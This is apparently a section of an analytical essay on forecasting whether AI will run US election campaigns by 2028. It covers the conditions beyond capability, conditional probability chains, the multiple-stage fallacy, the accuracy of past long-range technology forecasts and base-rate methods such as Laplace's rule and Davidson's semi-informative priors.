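In the imagined 2028 campaign, bots held most of the conversations, but people made every decision. AI could also make the main decisions without doing most of the work, for example by directing 10,000 human canvassers. A forecaster therefore can't treat the chance that AI does most of the work as an upper limit on the chance that it makes the main decisions.

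### Conditions beyond ability

An AI that can do a campaign job in a test must also be reliable enough to use in public. Sanders and Schneier warned in 2023 that chatbots sometimes went off script. Models have improved greatly since then, but a campaign would send so many messages that even rare errors would matter. If one reply in 100,000 is scandalous and the bot sends five million, about 50 will be scandalous, and opponents could share screenshots of them. The required error rate depends on the job, because a clumsy fundraising email would do less damage than a racist message from the candidate.

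Cost matters too, and for chatbots most of it comes from recruiting people to talk to them. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited users to talk to a political chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which about five cents paid for running the AI. They assumed that one conversation in 20 changed a mind, as in their survey experiments, and estimated a cost of $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertisements. The chatbot figure fell to between $48 and $53 when they paid people to take part.

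The comparison depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey is assumed to survive in real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this, and the median answer was 14%. For a cautious estimate, the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. At 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025. A more persuasive model would lower the chatbot's cost per vote, but making the AI free to run would hardly change it.

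Campaigns also need legal permission. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that federal law does not yet regulate advertisements with deepfakes (realistic AI imitations of people), but more than 30 states had passed some kind of law by June 2026. Most of these laws require a label on the advertisement, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*, although Minnesota bans unauthorised deepfakes of candidates that aim to hurt them or influence the election. These rules largely allow AI to write messages or plan a budget. AI companies can be stricter, and OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans using its models to produce or distribute messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign could get around this ban by using a free model that anyone can download.

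Voters may disapprove of AI campaigners and still be willing to talk to them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue they cared about. They then told each person about an opposing campaign that wanted to talk to them through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. On a seven-point scale, Americans rated the chatbot's approach 0.58 points less acceptable than the human's and judged the organisation behind it 0.55 points more harshly. The British results were similar. But people in both countries were as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human. Nobody in the experiment had such a conversation, so people might respond differently to a real message. If they do respond as they said they would, voters' dislike of AI wouldn't stop campaigns from using it, though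 the campaigns could lose goodwill.

Campaigns themselves must be willing to use AI, and Campaigns & Elections describes the industry as notoriously slow to adopt new technology. Betsy Hoover, who worked on Barack Obama's first presidential campaign and now runs a fund that invests in Democratic campaign technology, told the publication that many campaign methods had barely changed in the 18 years since that campaign. Consultants also have a personal stake, because they would be recommending software that does their work. Jonathan Barnes, who heads a Democratic digital firm, expects AI to mean smaller staffs and budgets, but thinks the need for human oversight and for the candidate's own voice will limit what campaigns hand over.

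Finally, rivals can buy similar tools. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* describes a Republican firm that uses AI to make hundreds of versions of an advertisement, and Democratic-aligned start-ups that sell AI for advertisements and fundraising. Rivals might also make a chatbot less persuasive just by calling it partisan. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe, 2026) found that a chatbot changes fewer minds when people think it is politically biased.

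If rival campaigns both use AI, their tools may cancel out, which makes the forecast "AI wins elections" less likely. But neither side could give up its tools without falling behind, so competition may still raise AI's share of the work on both sides, which makes the forecast "AI does most of the work" more likely.

### Combining the conditions

For a forecast to come true, all of its necessary conditions must hold together. The probability of this is a product in which each factor assumes that the earlier conditions have already held. For three conditions A, B and C:

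P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

When one condition affects how likely another is, multiplying their overall chances can give an estimate that is far off. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will be reliable enough for a campaign. If it is, there is an 80% chance that campaigns will be willing to use it, and if it isn't, a 20% chance. The overall chance that campaigns are willing is then 50%. Multiplying the two overall chances gives 25%, but the chance that AI is reliable enough and campaigns are willing to use it is 50% × 80%, or 40%.

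With five conditions that each have an 80% chance, the result depends on how they are connected:

| How the five conditions are connected | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|
| They stand or fall together | 80% |
| They share a cause, such as fast AI progress | 44% in the example below |
| They are independent | 33% |
| Exactly one of them always fails | 0% |

In the example with a shared cause, AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each condition has a 95% chance of holding if progress is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow, or 80% overall. The chance that all five hold is about 77% with fast progress and 12% with slow progress, or 44% overall.

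Most of the conditions for AI campaigning probably share causes. Better models are likely to be more reliable and to make campaign managers more willing to use them. But progress on one condition may make another harder to meet. If chatbots became so persuasive that they frightened legislators, the law would be less likely to allow their use in campaigns.

Running the calculation backwards can also test a confident forecast. Suppose AI will play the bigger role in 2028 only if six conditions hold: it is able to, it is reliable, its cost is acceptable, the law permits it, voters accept it and campaigns are willing to use it. If Harari's "quite likely" means 75%, the probabilities of these conditions, each given that the earlier ones hold, must average about 95%. Anyone who thinks 95% is too high for campaigns' willingness must either put another condition even higher or lower the forecast.

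### Do long lists push the estimate too low?

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a tiny number. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave each a 50% chance, which made about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

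Yudkowsky thinks such estimates go wrong in three ways. First, when people imagine that the early stages have succeeded, they don't raise their estimates for the later ones enough. After months of winning, Trump would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August 2015. Second, people forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. For example, a campaign could hide its use of AI if voters wouldn't accept it, or find a billionaire to pay if the costs were high. Third, people avoid giving very high probabilities, so a sceptic can lower the total by adding stages, even ones that are almost certain.

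Silver's forecast is only one case, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities had been conditional on the earlier steps and that he saw only one serious route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to properly imagine several surprising things having already happened, but he defended the method, partly because businesses use it successfully to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy.

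Kaufman's business example works better than most AI forecasts could, because a business can measure how many of the people who pass one step go on to pass the next. Chen and colleagues could do this for part of their chain. One of their advertisements reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Nobody has a similar record of how often campaigns hand over their strategy once AI has become reliable.

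People who don't list the conditions for a forecast tend to guess too high, which is the main argument for listing them. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe an experiment in which people chose between two bets. One was to draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was to draw red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, which had a 48% chance of success, to the single draw, which had a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people start from the 90% and don't adjust far enough downwards. They add that a plan or a new product also succeeds only if everything in a series goes right. The same is true of AI taking over campaigning, and the argument that it will do so because it is good with language leaves out most of the series.

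*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) shows how far a long list of required steps can lower an estimate. It asks whether AI will do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043, and multiplies ten conditional probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, to get 0.4%. The judges of the contest it was written for put the chance of a similar milestone at roughly 10% to 45%. The ten probabilities average about 58%, and an average of 79% would have given 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they argue that their steps are all necessary and that they took the earlier steps into account when estimating the later ones. This lowered some of the later probabilities because they thought, for example, that success with AI would make war and strict regulation more likely.

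One way to check for this bias is to repeat the estimate with a shorter list. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in which AI systems seize power from humanity. He got about 5% by multiplying six conditional probabilities, and about 5% again with only three. The agreement didn't reassure him much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. He also warned that a short list can hide conditions, and that the product is a lower bound because catastrophe could come by another route. Using low and high values for the six factors gave answers from about 1% to 40%, so the result depended far more on the probabilities he chose than on which of the two lists he used.

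Experiments haven't settled the dispute. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found hardly any tests of whether multiplying probabilities improves yes-or-no forecasts. The closest research is on estimating quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two studies in which people broke a quantity into factors and multiplied them. This improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six others. Since neither method has a proven advantage, it makes sense to estimate the outcome both directly and by multiplying the probabilities of its conditions. If the direct estimate is 40% and the product is 5%, the forecaster should look for conditions that aren't necessary, probabilities that don't assume the earlier conditions were met, and steps that the direct estimate missed.

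### The same breakdown for school teaching

Suppose someone predicts that AI will take over school teaching by 2040. The job includes explaining a subject, marking work, planning lessons, keeping order, noticing that a child is unhappy and talking to parents. A three-week trial with a few hundred randomly chosen pupils can measure how well an AI tutor explains fractions, but not whether children will still want to learn after five years of such lessons. However well AI does on tests, schools would still need an adult who can stop a fight.

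All four readings also apply here. AI could help with marking, do most of the explaining and marking while an adult supervises, decide what each child studies, or run a school without adults. The conditions beyond ability change more. Parents take the place of voters, and education authorities that of campaign managers. Competition also has a different effect, because two schools with equally good AI tutors can both teach their pupils more, but two candidates with equally good chatbots can't both win. Parents' acceptance and legal permission are closely linked, because parents help elect the people who write the rules for schools. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would probably make the forecast too low.

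## How often have long-range technology forecasts come true?

Forecasters who break a prediction into conditions still have to use their own judgement on each one, and the record of earlier forecasts provides an outside check. Several researchers have collected old technology forecasts and counted how many came true. For forecasts made more than ten years ahead, their figures range from 14% to 76%. Some subjects are easier to forecast than others, but much of the gap arises because the researchers defined "came true" differently.

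### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

The best-known set of long-range technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. They listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely to arrive before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts from industry and universities graded the list on a five-point scale from "Bingo" through "Okay", "Not Yet" and "Oops" to "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better.

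*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), a review for Open Philanthropy, reports that about 45% of the forecasts were judged to have come true. Experts gave some of their highest marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. They gave some of their lowest to the forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

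Success depended heavily on the subject. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than about half in every other field. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) argued that anyone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and medicine, as the Hudson Institute did, would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large area where the same method would have predicted too little.

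Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than a 45% success rate justified. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 less likely innovations separately, at odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%, from which Muehlhauser infers that they gave everything on the main list more than 83%. If they gave each forecast 90%, their average Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. In their defence, they wrote that the book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, although it is hard to read a list of "very likely" innovations as anything but predictions.

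### Right event, wrong year

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) studied about 300 forecasts and applied a stricter test than Albright's panel, which had to decide only whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. The event had to happen within a margin on either side of the predicted year equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38–39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, but only 14% of the longer ones did.

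Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of the forecasts, and only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when something would happen. Asking experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. Forecast dates were as likely to be too early as too late.

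Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy with forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 on subjects such as technology, population, energy and the economy. Mullins could check 435 forecasts and set aside 12 with extreme errors. The table shows the results for the five main methods.

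| Method | Forecasts | Event happened at some point | Event happened within the allowed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 78 | 67% | 49% |
| Describing trends without measurements | 36 | 69% | 42% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 107 | 59% | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 33% | 17% |

Forecasts based on measured trends again did best on timing, but expert forecasts did worst even on whether the event happened, the opposite of the earlier finding. This is weak evidence against experts in general, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study.

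The two reviews also differ on how accuracy changes with range. Mullins found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that, whereas Fye and colleagues had found a steep fall. The difference might come from the choice of documents, because Open Philanthropy had picked Mullins's partly for their analytical rigour. The mix of subjects doesn't explain it, since 37% of Mullins's technology forecasts succeeded.

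Even with a steady success rate, distant forecasts could be less accurate than near ones. The 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a 30-year forecast, so forecasters' errors, measured in years, could triple between those ranges without lowering the success rate.

Mullins agreed with the earlier study that forecasters are too early about as often as they are too late. But we can measure a timing error only if the event has happened, and 187 of the 423 forecasts had no actual date to compare with. Some of these were about quantities such as economic growth, where a miss can go in either direction. If a forecaster named a year for an invention that still hasn't arrived, however, the year was too early. Censoring leaves out such cases, so it also makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

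### Ready for use, or in use?

The 76% comes from Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a military analyst's book, an Army project and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

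Under Kott and Perconti's standard, a forecast was entirely true if anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale, or used one in the field, even as an experiment. They chose to test feasibility rather than adoption because whether a weapon is used also depends on politics and on whether there is a war. A similar test for the 2028 election would be whether anyone had built an AI that could run a campaign, even if no candidate had used it.

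Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. If a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available provided research went well, Kott and Perconti changed this to say that it would be available. The score therefore can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident. The list also includes forecasts that were nearly opposite. The novel had an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while the analyst's book ruled out such guns on ground or air platforms, so one of the two was almost bound to be right.

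Of the same 81 forecasts, the assessors judged 81% to be at least half true. Kott and Perconti considered 89% successful in the sense that they had pointed to a promising line of research, whether or not it had yet produced the predicted system. A research manager might reasonably use the 89% figure, but a general whose plans depend on having the predicted weapon could not.

Adoption and its consequences are probably harder to forecast than feasibility. Kay noted in 1998 that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but that people did not want them. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Technical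 expertise was at best weakly associated with accuracy. If the same holds for AI, an engineer who correctly predicts a persuasive chatbot may be no better than others at predicting its effect on an election.

### Probabilities over 25 years

Most of the forecasters in these reviews gave no probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters for probabilities in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

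Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of about 20 countries or groups would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

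The table compares the Brier scores of specialists in each subject, the other forecasters, and a simple baseline that assigns every event the same probability, the base rate, which is the share of events that happened. The baseline relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that share.

| Subject and range | Events that happened | Specialists | Others | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
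| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Everyone's accuracy fell as the forecasting range grew, but it fell much faster for borders than for nuclear weapons. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists still had only about half the error of the base-rate method. On borders, the specialists did no better than the others, and both groups beat the base rate by only about a tenth. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the engineering needed to build a bomb is better understood than the politics that breaks up a state.

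The nuclear result is good evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. On average, the specialists gave a 72% chance to the declarations that came within that time and 9% to those that did not. But the successes involve only India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. About 65% of their answers were zero. A zero for a country like Sweden earns a perfect score without much insight, although the specialists kept their lead when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the three countries that declared.

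Stating probabilities also makes a difference in economics, where Mullins found the lowest success rate of any subject, 18%. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) tested six statistical models on long annual records of ten economic variables in many countries. Some very simple models, which give a range of values with probabilities, were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead. Such models need long records of the variable they forecast, which don't exist for a milestone that has never happened.

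### How much can one learn from these percentages?

Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting, the source of several of the warnings about vague criteria and missing baselines, concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from past exercises. Most of its seven reasons cast doubt on the success rates above.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy points out that the growth of the internet could have fulfilled this in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Mullins had to interpret another 1964 forecast, that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, because they had been using the bazooka since 1942. In contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that the concentration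 of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and passed 380 around 2006, so the forecast was wrong, although it would count as a success under the 30% rule.

Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if the right data are missing. A 1967 forecast put the number of people aged 14 or over in the United States at about 232 million by 2000, but the two sources that Mullins found disagreed, and one of them started counting at 15. Mullins considered 761 forecasts clear enough to assess but could check only 57% of them. Of those checked, 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate for all 761 would be 20% if every unchecked forecast had failed and 63% if every one had succeeded.

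Without stated probabilities, nobody can say whether 35% is a good result. A baseline would help, and Mullins calculated that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time. Mullins reports that every method did better than this, but experts scored 17%. The mistake comes from the statistical test, which could show that a method was worse than guessing but not that it was better. Open Philanthropy doesn't find the 21% baseline convincing and advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. Kott and Perconti had no baseline, so we can't tell whether a well-read soldier would also have scored 76%.

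Weak incentives for accuracy are another reason for doubt. In most of the exercises that Open Philanthropy examined, nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to take care. The novelist on Kott and Perconti's list presumably cared more about entertaining readers than about being accurate.

It is also hard to tell why some forecasts did better than others. In Mullins's data, every forecast from unmeasured trends came from one NASA report on space technology. Its 42% success rate might be due to the method, the subject or NASA's knowledge of its own plans. To separate these causes, researchers would need to assign methods to forecasters at random.

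Open Philanthropy questions how far the record of past forecasts applies to forecasters today. Those who know about base rates and have practised calibration might do better than people did in 1967. But a quick forecast about an unprecedented event might be less accurate than those of Tetlock's volunteers, who answered precise questions about kinds of events that had happened before.

A forecaster's measured accuracy also depends on who does the grading. According to the futurist Andy Hines, the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his own predictions were exactly right and only 3% were wrong. The blogger Dan Luu graded Kurzweil's predictions and put his accuracy at 7%. The two may not have counted the same predictions, but a gap this large is a good reason to ignore the scores forecasters give themselves.

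Given these objections, none of the percentages is a reliable estimate of the chance that a new forecast will come true. They are too rough even to show whether forecasters did better in the 1960s or the 1990s. The evidence that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident is stronger. Their wording implied that 83% of their forecasts would come true, and the judges would have had to wrongly mark about 40 of the 100 as failures for the real rate to be that high. The finding that computing forecasts did better than others is also fairly solid, since three teams reached it using different forecasts and different rules.

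### Does the better record in computing carry over to AI?

Albright's 80% would be weak evidence on its own, because the 100 forecasts covered nine fields and some field will always score highest. Even if 20 of the forecasts were about computers and communication, 16 successes would be compatible with a true rate from under 60% to over 90%. But Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for 38 forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, compared with 0.65 for 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

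Albright's explanation is that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers becoming more capable and cheaper, and that both trends continued. Lower costs also helped sustain them, because more people could afford to experiment and contribute improvements. If he is right, forecasts about any technology with similar trends should have the same advantage. That may well include AI, which benefits directly from cheaper computing power.

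The first problem with this argument is that forecasters can't be sure beforehand which trends will last. Albright already knew which ones had continued when he explained the successes. Transport and materials also had long histories of progress in 1966, and Kay argues that people who projected them forward expected too much. Kurzweil relied on exponential trends continuing, in computing and other fields, and still did badly by Luu's count.

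The other problem is that a trend helps only if one knows how much progress the milestone requires. Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts mostly described cheaper and more widespread versions of things that already existed, such as computers and satellites. The 1964 RAND study's prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 was closer to a modern AI milestone. Computers improved enormously in those 36 years, but Open Philanthropy could not tell whether the forecast had come true. It is unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would count, and improvements in computing don't resolve that ambiguity. Surveys and tournaments about AI provide more direct evidence than an analogy with computing.

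The analogy is therefore most useful for forecasts that AI will do something it already does, such as drafting campaign messages, better and at lower cost. It gives less support to Harari's prediction for 2028, which also requires campaigns to change how they work. Such changes can be predictable, and the pervasive use of computers in business was one of Kahn and Wiener's most successful forecasts. But their forecast covered 33 years, much longer than the four years in Harari's.

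## How does one get from past cases to a probability for a given date?

A forecaster can put a probability on 2028 by starting from a base rate, which is the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened, and adjusting it for what is known about AI campaigning. Forecasters call the set of past cases the reference class. Choosing it is the hard part because every event belongs to many classes.

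Harari's prediction can be classed as a long-range technology forecast, and past success rates for those range from 14% to 76%, depending on who counted. It can also be classed as a case of a new campaign technology taking over most of the work within two elections, or as a case of AI doing something it has not done in 70 years of research. A forecaster could defend a starting probability of 40% using the first class and 3% using the last.

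A good reference class contains cases that resemble the milestone in the features that affect its probability. For the 2028 election, these include how much work the technology must take over, how long it has to do so, and how much people must change their habits to use it. But requiring cases to match on more features leaves fewer of them. The United States has held dozens of presidential elections, but only one since capable chatbots appeared.

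Forecasters may also be tempted to pick the class that gives the answer they already believe. Someone who expects AI campaigns will think of Facebook, while a sceptic will think of factory electrification. Listing several classes before working out any rates, then weighting each by its relevance, partly protects against this. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, recommends roughly this procedure, though he admits that each step requires debatable judgement.

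### An event that has never happened

AI has never run a presidential campaign, so dividing past occurrences by past opportunities gives a probability of zero. The same calculation would rule out every new invention. The usual remedy is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun would rise the next day.

The rule assumes that the event has the same chance of happening in every trial, and that this chance is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. *Laplace’s Rule of Succession*, a page on the forum LessWrong, explains it with billiard balls. Roll a marker ball so that it is equally likely to stop anywhere along the table. Its distance from the left edge represents the unknown chance. Each further ball is a trial, and the event happens if that ball stops to the left of the marker. Before anyone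 rolls a ball, every left-to-right order is equally likely, and the rule follows in four steps:

1. If the event doesn't happen in *n* trials, the marker is the leftmost of *n* + 1 balls. The chance of this is 1/(*n* + 1).
2. If it doesn't happen in the next *m* trials either, the marker is the leftmost of *n* + *m* + 1 balls. The chance of this is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
3. Dividing the second chance by the first gives the probability that the next *m* trials pass without the event, given that the first *n* did. This is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).
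4. The chance of at least one occurrence in the next *m* trials is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. In the 70 years since, AI has not run a presidential campaign, and two years remain until the end of 2028. If each year is a trial, the rule gives 2/73, or about 3%. If the trials are instead presidential elections since capable chatbots appeared, there has been one, in 2024, and one more is due by 2028. The rule then gives 1/3, about 12 times as high.

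Part of this gap comes from the choice of unit. Counting all 18 presidential elections from 1956 to 2024 gives 1/20, or 5%, nearly twice the figure for the same period counted in years. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with an imaginary region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. The chance of another quiet decade is 67% if the decade counts as one trial and 52% if it counts as ten. Sevilla and Erdil solve this by treating time as continuous. After a period *T* without the event, the chance that it happens within a further period *t* is *t*/(*T* + *t*).

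Their formula again gives about 3% for 2028 if the count starts in 1956. It gives about 32% if the count starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, because four years have passed since then and nearly two remain. The formula removes the arbitrary unit, but the forecaster still has to choose the start date, which causes most of the gap.

According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on LessWrong, the count should start when the event becomes significantly more likely. 1956 is much too early by that standard. No computer of the 1960s could have run a campaign, so the early decades provide little evidence about 2028, and counting them as failed attempts makes the estimate too low.

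Starting in 2022 is easier to defend, but it leaves so little data that the answer comes almost entirely from the rule's own assumptions. With no trials, the rule gives a 50% chance that the event happens in the first one. It would have given AI an even chance of running a campaign in 2024, and the same post points out that it would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after a second country had the bomb. A single failure lowers that 50% to the figure of 1/3, and the rule can give the same figure for almost anything that didn't happen in 2024. The Libertarian, Green and Constitution parties and the independents all failed to win the presidency that year, so the rule would give each of the four a 1/3 chance in 2028, or 133% in total.

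The rule also ignores what the milestone is. It gives the same probability to a campaign in which bots hold most of the conversations as to one without any humans, which the Constitution rules out. And it assumes the chance stays constant over time, although AI has improved greatly since 2024. Its estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy estimated when AGI might arrive. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and at no greater cost. Laplace's rule, counted in years from 1956, gave a 20% (16/81) chance of AGI between 2020 and the end of 2036. Davidson thought this was too high because the rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years.

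His main change was to lower the chance of success on the first trial from 50% to 1/*N*. In his standard version, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials becomes *m*/(*n* + *m* + *N* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case in which *N* is 2. Raising *N* has the same effect as adding years of failure before the count begins.

Davidson called the result a "semi-informative prior". A prior is a probability held before considering further evidence. This one is partly informed, because *N* comes from reference classes, but it leaves out everything about how AI systems work and how good they are. He used four classes, and the last column below shows the result of applying his formula to each.

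| Reference class | Davidson's evidence | Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | 1 in 300 (cautious) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 4–12% |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in ten years | Below 1 in 100 | Below 9% |
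| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1 in 130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year | 1 in 170 | 6% |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considered them the least relevant class because solving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. He considered the first class the most relevant, although a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. He chose 1 in 300, which gives about 4% by 2036, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

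Counting in years treats 1960 and 2020 as equally good opportunities, although far more people were working on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore tried two other kinds of trial: a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers had put into AI, and a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system. If either grows quickly, more trials fit into each year. Counting researchers' work raised his central estimate from 4% to 8%, because he assumed it was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. Counting computing power raised it from 4% to 15%, partly because he also gave weight to a later start date.

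Davidson then combined the three versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. His overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 (with a plausible range of 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the 2036 figure would fall to 4.6%. In 2026, the experts in the LEAP survey gave a much higher probability, about 20% by 2039. They presumably considered what AI can now do, which Davidson deliberately left out.

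Critics objected to both the model and its use of a single probability. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the model on LessWrong, called the model useless because it had no clear "first trial" that anyone could sensibly assign a probability. Davidson published three academic reviews with the report. One reviewer called the report the most serious attempt at the question so far but wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. The reviewer argued that a single probability hides the difference between knowing that a coin is fair and knowing nothing about it. The reviewer also argued that the chance of success would change after each breakthrough or a change of government.

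Leaving out technical progress also has a large effect. When Epoch AI compared forecasting models, Davidson's had a median date after 2100, while a model based on the computing power needed to match the brain had a median of 2052. Epoch AI's staff rated Davidson's the best of the models that relied on broad historical comparisons, but on average they gave more weight to the computing-power model.

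Davidson's formula is still useful for the campaign forecast. Suppose someone thought in early 2024 that AI had a 10% chance of running a campaign in the first election with capable chatbots. If that didn't happen, the chance for 2028 is 1/11, or 9%. A starting figure of 20% would give 17%, and one of 5% would still give about 5%. One election without an AI-run campaign is weak evidence, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the starting figure, which the formula doesn't provide.

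### How long technologies take to spread

Another kind of base rate is the lag between a technology's first working use and its wide adoption. It suits Harari's forecast better than a count of years without AGI does, because his forecast is about adoption.

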